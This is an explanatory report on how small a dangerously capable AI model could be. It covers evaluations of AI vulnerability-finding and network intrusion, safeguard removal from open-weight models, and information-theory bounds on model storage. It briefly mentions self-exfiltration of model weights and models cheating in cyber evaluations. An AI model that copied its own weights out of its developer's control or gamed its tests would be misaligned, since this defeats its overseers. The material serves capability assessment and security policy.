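# How small a dangerously capable AI model can be made: estimating the lower bound

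## What "small" and "lower bound" mean for an AI model

An AI language model is a very large file of numbers, plus a short program that does arithmetic with them. Some models have abilities that could do serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a weapon. The lower bound on the size of a dangerous model is the least storage, hardware and training computation that any model would need to have such an ability. This bound has to be estimated, because it also covers models that do not exist yet. An estimate has to combine theory about how much information a file can hold with measurements of how far existing models can be shrunk before they fail.

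### Parameters, tokens and experts

Each number in the file is a parameter, or weight, and "the weights" means all of them together. Parameters start out random, as a teaching page from the University of New Mexico (2026) explains, and training then adjusts them billions of times to make the model better at predicting text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

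A computer stores each parameter as a row of bits (ones and zeros), and eight bits make a byte. Finished models are commonly stored at a precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, a billion parameters take up two billion bytes, or two gigabytes.

Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. During training, the model predicts each next token in real text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Running the model, called inference, does not change the parameters. The model computes one token, adds it to the text so far, and computes the next.

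Training and running a model both require arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (one multiplication and one addition), while training takes about 6 because the program must also work out how to change each parameter.

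A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token. A mixture of experts has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts and uses 8 of them per token, plus one shared expert that it uses for every token, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*. It has 1 trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active per token. The inactive parameters still have to be available, because the router may pick them for the next token. Google offers a mixture of experts with 26 billion parameters and tells users to load all of them into memory, although only about 4 billion are active per token.

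### Three sizes that can move apart

"Small" may refer to the number of bytes needed to store a model. This number depends on the model's total parameters and the bits used to store each one, and it determines how long the file takes to copy.

Or they may mean the hardware needed to run it. The machine's memory must fit the weights plus some working space, which grows with the length of the text. Its speed, in FLOP per second, determines how fast the model generates tokens, and the number of active parameters matters more for this than the total.

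The compute needed to train the model is a separate quantity, roughly 6 times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. The developer does this computation once, and a thief who copies the finished weights or a member of the public who downloads them does not have to repeat it.

Two real models show how far these quantities can differ. Qwen3-32B is a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which trained every Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of K2.6, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The last rows of the table are calculated with the approximations above and leave out the shorter training stages that follow the main one.

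| | Qwen3-32B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 36 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Storage at 16 bits per parameter | 64 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Arithmetic to run, per token | 64 billion FLOP | 64 billion FLOP |
| Compute to train | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Qwen3-32B needs about a thirtieth of the disk space of the other model but took more than twice the computation to train. The two models need the same amount of arithmetic per token to run.

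These models differ in ability, so the table cannot show what happens when ability stays fixed. Sardana and colleagues calculated this for a hypothetical developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to put 2 trillion tokens through it. They measured quality by a model's average error in predicting text (its loss). Training a 7-billion-parameter model on enough text to match the larger one would take more compute than training the larger one. But the smaller model takes less compute to run, so the developer would still save 17% of the total compute over the model's life.

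In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model named Chinchilla and concluded that the best use of a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi et al., 2026) checked the published figures for 257 models. The median dense model with 10 to 100 billion parameters was trained on 210 tokens per parameter, and the median below 1 billion on about 6,800. Because the smallest models tend to be trained on the most data per parameter, a low parameter count is weak evidence of a low training cost.

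Repeated attempts also complicate estimates of the compute needed to run a model. A 7-billion-parameter model can produce ten answers with the arithmetic that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being right, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is. This helps only where someone can tell which answer is right, which is easy for a password or a working piece of code. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) included repeated attempts in its calculation of how best to use a training budget, and the answer shifted sharply toward smaller models trained on far more text. All of the models it tested had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result for large models is an extrapolation.

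Which measure of size matters depends on what it is used for. A developer's security team must guard against theft of the weights and against self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. For both threats, bytes matter most to the team, because an egress limit (a cap on how much data can leave a computer system in a given time) delays a large file longer than a small one. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, need to know which small models are worth testing. They may not have long to decide, since open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones according to the International AI Safety Report (2025). Lawmakers have mostly focused on training compute, because some of their rules apply only above a set number of FLOP.

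### Demonstrated size and lower bound

Suppose the smallest model known to have some ability has 10 billion parameters. This is the ability's demonstrated size. We then know that 10 billion parameters are enough, but 1 billion may also be enough. A lower bound is a claim that every possible model below a certain size lacks the ability, including models nobody has tried to build, so no list of existing models can establish it.

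The smallest model shown to have an ability can be far larger than the ability requires. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects, are an example. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. According to Stanford HAI (2025), the smallest model to score above 60% in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed the same mark with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 60.9%. An analyst who took PaLM's size as the minimum in 2022 would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of at least 360, as became clear within a few years. MMLU doesn't test dangerous abilities, and the ratio may not carry over to them, but it would be the same mistake to assume that the smallest model shown to have a dangerous ability is the smallest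 possible.

A model's failure does not establish a lower bound either. In the same Qwen3 comparison, Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 26% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, but Qwen3's smallest model, with 0.6 billion, scored 53%. The Gemma result reflects how Google trained that model and is almost no evidence of how much capability can fit in a billion parameters.

What about a trend across many models? This is better evidence, though it still falls short. Hoffmann and colleagues summarized hundreds of training runs in a formula for the loss:

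L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. More training text shrinks the last term toward zero, but A/N^α stays the same. The formula therefore implies that a model below a certain size can never reach a given loss, however long it trains. In 2023 De Vries put this critical size at around 30% of the size of the Chinchilla-style model being matched.

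Sardana and colleagues looked for a lower limit by training 47 models, with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling as the number of tokens per parameter rose, and they found no evidence of a critical size, though only the 150-million-parameter model was trained on the full 10,000. At the highest ratios, extra text helped less than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict.

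The floor also depends on which fitted constants are used. As D goes to infinity in the formula, the critical size is about a tenth of the compute-optimal model with Hoffmann's constants, and about a twentieth with the constants that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all of their own runs, though even those did not describe their smallest model well. Including De Vries's figure, the three estimates of the floor span a factor of about six. Each fitted curve describes one way of building and training models, and a better way gives a new curve. That is roughly what happened between Alibaba's last two generations, when the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat its 72-billion-parameter predecessor on 10 of 15 tests.

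A true lower bound needs an argument that holds however the model is built. The most promising arguments count information. If an ability depends on facts that take a certain number of bits to store, and the model can neither work them out nor look them up, then no file with fewer bits can support that ability. These arguments always rest on assumptions, such as the model being unable to look things up, and they tend to give low bounds. The real minimum lies between the lower bound and the smallest size demonstrated so far. That range narrows when someone builds a smaller model with the ability or finds an argument for a higher bound.

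### Three ways of making a model smaller

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. Developers can quantize a finished model, which lowers its quality somewhat, or they can simulate the lower precision during training so that training adjusts the weights to compensate, as Google does for some versions of its Gemma models.

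Pruning removes individual weights or whole parts of a model, and engineers call the result sparse. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers cut a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model down to a dense model with 3.3 billion parameters.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Alibaba reported that training its small Qwen3 models this way gave better results than its full four-stage post-training process and took a tenth of the computing time.

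### Two example models

The calculations below use two hypothetical models. The smaller is a dense model with 30 billion parameters, close to Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has 30.7 billion according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. The larger is a mixture of experts with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, the same counts as Kimi K2 and K2.6.

At 16 bits per parameter, the dense model takes up 60 gigabytes and the mixture of experts 2,000. They need almost the same amount of arithmetic per token, 60 billion FLOP for the dense model and 64 billion for the mixture of experts. A limit on outgoing data would therefore constrain the mixture of experts much more than the dense model, while a limit on processor speed would affect both about equally. The mixture of experts is no longer at the upper end of what people can download. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an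 open-weight successor with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active.

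## Stating the dangerous capability to be bounded

"Able to break into computer networks" is too vague a description for estimating the smallest model that fits it. An assessor first has to specify the task, the success rate that counts as having the ability, the help available to the model (such as tools, search, hints or a human guide), and the running budget in attempts, tokens or dollars.

Unless the requirement sets a minimum score, a budget and a limit on outside help, a program with no parameters can meet it. Random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test such as MMLU. With an unlimited budget, random typing eventually produces any password. A random guess at k bits is right with probability 1/2^k, so success takes about 2^k guesses on average. For 20 bits that is about a million guesses, which a computer can make quickly if it can check each one. For 100 bits it is about 10³⁰, too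 many for any realistic budget. With unlimited help, the prompt could contain the finished answer, and the program would only have to copy it. The requirement also has to specify the task, which could be anything from writing a fraudulent email, which small models can do, to getting through the defenses of a large company.

### Recognizing a flaw in code already picked out

A dispute in April 2026 was essentially about these choices. The AI company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organizations. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) in widely used software. They included flaws in two operating systems, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

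In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that quite small models can find such flaws. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. AISLE extracted the one flawed function (a self-contained block of code) from FreeBSD, explained what the function did and which of its input came from the network, and asked eight models to assess its security. Each model answered in a single call, without tools or the ability to run code.

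All eight models found the flaw. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI with 3.6 billion active parameters and about 20 billion in total. The total is the relevant number for questions of storage or theft.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder to see because it depends on how the computer handles very large numbers. AISLE graded the answers from A+ to F, and the grades differed between models. The table gives results for the six models with known sizes. The last column comes from a later check on a repaired version of the FreeBSD function.

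| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Found FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD grade | Judged repaired FreeBSD code safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | Yes | C | 0 of 3 runs |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | Yes | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | Yes | F | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion | 5.1 billion | Yes | A+ | 3 of 3 |
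| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Yes | B- | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Yes | A- | 0 of 3 |

Neither column of sizes predicts the OpenBSD grades. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, got the best grade, while DeepSeek R1, with seven times as many, got a B-. Each grade rests on one answer, so some of the spread may be due to chance. The order changed again on a third test, a short program that looks vulnerable but is safe. GPT-OSS-20b judged it correctly, but GPT-OSS-120b and many larger closed models did not. AISLE first ran that test in May 2025, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 have since passed it. Fort calls this variation across tests jagged and concludes that no single model is best at security work.

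Tests on the repaired code cast more doubt on the claim about small models. After AISLE published its results, a reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the FreeBSD function with the flaw fixed, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then tested its models on both versions, usually three times each. Every model found the real flaw every time, but most also flagged the fixed code. A program that printed "vulnerable" for any input would have matched GPT-OSS-20b's score on both versions. This comparison slightly understates the model's ability, since its written answer on the flawed code identified the type of flaw and its severity. But nobody could use its verdicts to tell flawed code of this kind from sound code.

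The demonstrated size therefore depends on what counts as success. If explaining the flaw is enough, it is at most 20 billion total parameters. If the model must also recognize that the fixed code no longer has the flaw, it rises to 32 billion when two runs out of three must be right, and to 120 billion when all three must be. Even three correct runs are limited evidence of reliability, because a model that is right only 37% of the time would get all three right about once in 20 tries.

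### Finding the code in the first place

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether models could find the same two vulnerabilities when they had to search for them, which AISLE's models never had to do. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave each model the whole source file with a plain request to find the vulnerability. It ran five models eight times each: Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus.

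No model fully explained either flaw in any run on a whole file. On the OpenBSD file, Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in all eight runs but made it the main finding only once, and Opus 4.6 missed the function every time. On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven runs, each time after naming a wrong one, and GPT 5.4 named it outright in two.

When Semgrep supplied only the flawed function, the results improved a lot. All three closed models identified the FreeBSD flaw in every run. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 explained the whole flaw in one run and most of it in the other seven, but Gemini still failed in all eight.

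Semgrep replies that picking out the right function is the hard part, and that AISLE had done it for the models. It compares the result to the many vendors' announcements, made once everyone knew where Heartbleed was, that their tools could find this famous 2014 vulnerability. In its view, such a find means little unless the vendor also reports how many false alarms the tool raised. Semgrep also says that AISLE's prompts described how the flaws worked. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints and that the scores are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided scan.

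DeepSeek R1 is the only model that both companies tested on these two flaws, and its results suggest how much the prompt mattered. It found the FreeBSD flaw in all of AISLE's runs. Semgrep's text reports no successes for it on the same function, although the run-by-run table lists four of its eight answers as at least partly correct. Either way, it did worse in Semgrep's runs, which didn't include AISLE's explanation of the code. The companies may have used different versions of the model, so the prompt may not account for all of the difference.

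Semgrep's experiment showed that the whole-file task is much harder than the one AISLE set, even for strong models. It doesn't set a minimum size for finding these flaws, because it tested only large models and so doesn't show whether a small one could do as well. It also doesn't show that the models it tested are incapable of the search, because they were given only a single plain request. In Anthropic's setup, as Fort describes it, the model had far more help, since it could form a hypothesis about a file and test it by running the code.

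Fort answers that a well-designed system narrows the search before it consults the model, so a model in real use would often see isolated functions. Small models are also cheap enough to run on everything. Fort compares them to a thousand adequate detectives who can search everywhere, while one brilliant detective has to guess where to look. This argument about budgets is reasonable, but it depends on the false-alarm rate. Qwen3 32B wrongly flagged the repaired code in one of its three runs. At that rate, a model checking a codebase of 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw, would return more than 3,000 false alarms along with the real find. The rate may be lower for ordinary functions, which may be easier to clear than a repaired function that looks almost the same as the flawed one. AISLE's three runs on one function are too few to estimate it.

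Both companies' conclusions suit their products. AISLE sells a system that works with many models, and it argues that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells a scanner that applies fixed rules to code, and it found that such a scan followed by a language model did better than a language model reading whole files. Both published their raw results, which makes the bias easier to check for. AISLE also points to more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities that its system has found in real software. These support its claim about systems, but AISLE found them using a range of models, including Anthropic's, so they are weak evidence about small models.

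### Splitting a task into parts

Much of the disagreement goes away once the task is divided up. Fort lists five stages: scanning a large codebase for functions worth examining, spotting what is wrong with a given function, sorting real flaws from false alarms, writing a fix, and (for an attacker) building a working attack. Each stage has its own minimum size. If a single model has to do all of them, the minimum for the whole task is at least the largest of these:

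N(whole task) ≥ max(N₁, N₂, N₃, N₄, N₅)

The evidence for small models is good for the second stage, poor for the third, and almost nonexistent for the fifth. When asked follow-up questions, AISLE's models reasoned sensibly about whether an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none came up with the step that made Mythos's attack work. Several suggested other approaches, which AISLE did not test.

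A stage drops out of the formula when something other than the model does it. For example, an ordinary program can rank the files, and a human expert can throw out false alarms. The definition therefore has to specify what help the model gets. A small model may be dangerous when it works for a skilled team but not when it works alone, and the two cases have different minimum sizes. Search engines and long reasoning can also substitute for some of a model's size.

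Human help does not always add much, though. In an earlier study by the policy institute RAND, people attempted hacking challenges with AI chatbots from 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands by itself. Using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every one in under an hour with little guidance. Both the models and the tools had changed between the two studies, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. But it shows that a person with a chatbot is a poor proxy for a model with tools, and an assessor who tested only people with chatbots would have overestimated the minimum size of a dangerous model.

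### Attacks from start to finish

Keeping a long plan together is another part of the capability, and it is easy to leave off the list. A full intrusion can take a human expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a scoring system from Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Irregular treats solving isolated tasks and sustaining an intrusion to the end as different capabilities.

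Two models that perform almost equally well on single steps can differ widely in how often they complete a whole attack. If a task has n steps and a model completes each with probability p, without retries, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. A model with a 95% success rate per step finishes a 32-step attack about 19% of the time, while one with a 99% rate finishes about 72% of the time. In practice, attackers can often retry a failed step, which narrows the gap, but only if the model notices the failure.

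The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

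That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence of reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have such a streak only about 5% of the time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

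Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An assessor who cites the result should list all three conditions under help.

Zero Energy shows that the task is possible, but not at what model size, because OpenAI does not publish how many parameters these models have. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol do not establish a lower bound either, since a differently trained model of the same size might succeed.

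Results from open-weight models fit the idea that whole attacks demand more of a model than their separate parts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of these models with earlier closed ones. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, which tests a whole attack on a network, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The drop was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched a leading model five months older on the narrow tasks but did worse than a weaker model seven months older on the network. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests and cannot separate a lack of hacking skill from a lack of planning skill.

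The budget for running a model can change the ranking too. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in some of its comparisons over time, and says that this understates what the best models can do. On the networks, it allowed 100 million tokens per run. At list prices, such a run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with $85 could run the cheaper model 71 times. The extra runs help if that model sometimes gets past the hard step by luck, but not if it always stops at the same place. Comparing models at equal cost may therefore give a different minimum size than comparing them at equal tokens, and attackers are more likely to care about cost.

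### Pass marks and safeguards

Whole attacks either succeed or fail, but many dangerous abilities, such as knowledge, come in degrees. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety organization FAR.AI, measured dangerous knowledge in open-weight models before and after removing their safeguards, which are mostly training to refuse harmful requests. It tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Accuracy rose steadily with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed a similar pattern.

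Scores rise steadily with model size, with no natural threshold, so the minimum size depends on the pass mark. A straight line from the smallest model's score to the largest's, with size on a logarithmic scale, rises about 11.5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. On that line, a model needs about 20 billion parameters to score 70% and about 55 billion to score 75%, so raising the pass mark by five points nearly triples the minimum size. These estimates apply only to this family of models.

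Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' accuracy but greatly increased their compliance with dangerous requests. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of these requests. Without safeguards, they complied with up to 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated each model's effective danger by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance rate. At 85% accuracy, a compliance rate of 5% gives 0.04 and a rate of 95% gives 0.81.

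By this measure, the original models were about equally dangerous at every size, because the larger ones knew more but also refused more. The danger rose with size only after the researchers removed the safeguards. An assessor estimating a minimum size from the models as released would have concluded that size made little difference, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip its safeguards cheaply.

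The method of removal also matters. Retraining the models to comply made their answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, and the damage was greater in the smaller models. Editing the weights without training did almost no such damage. A test that used only retraining could make small models look weaker than they are.

The measure has clear limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The knowledge questions were harmless, so a model might do worse on the dangerous material they stand in for. A model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would still score 0.25 by guessing. Answering a multiple-choice question about biology is also very different from guiding someone through laboratory work, which includes some stages that a language model cannot carry out.

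### A specification to fill in

An assessor can record the four items in a form like the one below, which also has a line for the kind of size meant. The example entries are invented.

When the claim is a demonstrated size, the form should record exactly what help the testers gave the model. For a lower bound, it should allow as much help as a real attacker could arrange, because a bound that holds for a model working alone may fail once the model can use a search engine. The task line should also state which shortcuts do not count as success, since AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

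| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Starting point, finished result, who checks it, what does not count, and which parts someone else does | Start from a whole codebase and report a previously unknown serious flaw. The software's maintainers confirm it. Copying a published report does not count. An ordinary scanner ranks the files first. |
| Success rate | Share of attempts that must succeed, number of attempts tested, false alarms allowed | Half of 20 codebases, with at most 10 false alarms in each |
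| Help | Tools, search, hints, human guidance, extra training, state of the safeguards | Can run code. No internet, hints or human guidance. Safeguards removed without loss of quality. |
| Running budget | Limit on tokens, attempts, time or money | $500 per codebase, with any number of attempts |
| Kind of size | Bytes of storage, hardware to run, or training compute | Bytes of storage, counting total parameters |

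## Counting the information a model must store

Many dangerous capabilities depend partly on facts, such as which versions of a program have a particular flaw. A file of n bits can be in only 2^n different states, and counting those states gives a lower bound on the size of any model that holds the facts.

### The counting bound

A model with W weights of b bits each has bW bits of weights, which can be set in 2^(bW) different ways. The same program with the same weights gives the same answers, so changing the weights can produce at most 2^(bW) different sets of answers.

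Now think of a fact as a link between a key, such as a person's name, and a value, such as the year that person was born. With K keys and V possible values for each, there are V options for the first key, V for the second and so on, which makes V^K possible sets of facts. A model design that can store any of these sets needs a different setting of the weights for each one:

2^(bW) ≥ V^K

Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives the bound:

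bW ≥ K × log₂(V)

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove by counting that a model needs at least as many weight settings as there are possible sets of facts it might have to store. For example, three weights of two bits each have 64 settings, just enough for three keys with four possible values each, which can be paired in 4³ = 64 ways. A fourth key raises the number of possible sets to 256, and at least 192 of them cannot be stored, whatever the model's design.

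Falling slightly short of the bound is almost as bad as falling far short, because a file that is 20 bits too small can encode at most one in 2²⁰ of the possible sets of facts, or about one in a million.

The bound applies to bits, so a parameter count means little without the precision of each parameter. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer (the design behind most current language models) can memorize N yes-or-no labels with only about √N parameters, ignoring some slowly growing factors. For a million labels, that is about 1,000 parameters, but each needs about 1,000 bits of precision, so the total is still about a million bits.

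Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that no such bound can hold for one particular list of facts, because a programmer could write the list into the program and use no weights at all. An assessor can mostly close this loophole by counting the program's size along with the weights. The bound still assumes that the facts are incompressible, meaning that no pattern allows a program to work out some of them from the others.

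A pass mark below 100% lowers the requirement. By a standard result in information theory, a model that is right a fraction a of the time, on facts with V equally likely values, must store at least this many bits per fact:

log₂(V) − H(a) − (1 − a) × log₂(V − 1)

Here H(a) = −a log₂(a) − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right. On a four-option question, perfect recall takes 2 bits, 70% accuracy takes about 0.64 bits, and 25% accuracy, which guessing achieves, takes none. Setting the pass mark at 70% rather than 100% therefore cuts the storage bound to about a third.

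### The shortest possible program

Real facts have patterns, so the smallest file that reproduces them may be much smaller than a plain list. The ideal measure of that minimum size is Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed in the 1960s. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs exactly the given data and then stops.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example of the digits 01 repeated n times. A million repetitions take two million bits to write out, but a program needs only an instruction to repeat 01 and the number one million. According to *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), the more regularities and rules an object has, the shorter the program that can describe it.

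Most strings of bits have no such shortcut, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are more than 10 bits shorter than a string of n bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 1,000 n-bit strings can be shortened by that much.

The idea also applies to tasks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. For a dangerous capability, the ideal minimum is the shortest program that passes the assessor's test. Any model that passes, together with the code that runs it, is itself such a program, so the two together can't be shorter than this minimum. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that a translator between two programming languages has a fixed length, so switching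 languages changes the complexity by at most that amount.

No procedure can compute this minimum in general. Proving that a program is the shortest would require running every shorter program and checking that it fails. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can tell them apart from programs that are merely slow (the halting problem). A search can still run all the programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that has worked so far. The search finds smaller and smaller sizes that are known to be enough, but there is no way to tell in general when it has reached the minimum.

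A limit on running time and memory makes the minimum size computable in principle, because every program then either finishes within the limit or fails. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, so nobody could test them all. The minimum also depends on the limit, because with more time and memory a shorter program can make up for missing information with a long search.

### How much trained models store

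Since the ideal minimum is out of reach, researchers have measured how much information trained models hold. They usually create data with a known number of bits, train models of several sizes on it, and test how much each one retains.

Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million fictional people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. These attributes have about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so each person's attributes contained 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the facts in ordinary English sentences with varied wording. They trained models based on OpenAI's GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. They calculated how many bits each model had stored from the probability it assigned to each correct value.

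The best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. When the data contained less than about 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. After some training on questions about half of the people, they could also answer questions about the other half, so they had learned more than how to repeat the sentences.

At 1,000 exposures, two newer designs, LLaMA and Mistral, stored about as much as GPT-2. A mixture of experts with 32 experts per layer stored only 1.3 times less per total parameter than a dense model, although it used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. The capacity to store facts therefore depends mainly on total parameters. If the same ratios held at larger sizes, the 1-trillion-parameter example model could store about 25 times as many bits as the 30-billion-parameter one.

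Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models at 16 bits per parameter and then quantized them. Reducing the parameters to 8 bits had a negligible effect, so the models still stored 2 bits of knowledge per 8-bit parameter, a quarter of the absolute limit. Reducing them to 4 bits lowered the knowledge stored to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

The 4-bit model's file is half the size of the 8-bit model's but stores about a third as much information. A 30-bit fact takes about 15 bytes in the 8-bit model and 21 in the 4-bit model, so the 4-bit model needs a larger file to store the same facts. This result applies to one quantization method from before 2024. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need training that takes the lower precision into account.

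In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 random tokens instead of text. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a whole sequence carried 704. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. If a sequence can be encoded in 100 bits using the model's predictions, the model has stored the other 604. Morris and colleagues kept enlarging the dataset until the total number of bits stored stopped rising.

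The total leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, although it doubled the file size. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95.

Song and Ye (2026) used a similar method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* but got only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had to memorize a random label for each set of four random tokens. Each label had 115 possible values, so it carried about 6.8 bits.

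| Study | What the models stored | Parameters in the models | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 1 million to 500 million | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 million to 500 million | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 100,000 to 20 million | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
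| Song and Ye | One random label per example | 5,550 to about 20,700 | 0.785 |

### Why the measurements differ

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from what the researchers counted. A model trained on biographies also has to learn how English sentences work, which uses capacity but isn't counted, whereas the random-token experiments include every token in the count. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single biography with fixed wording, the models stored slightly less, which they attribute to the models also memorizing sentence structure.

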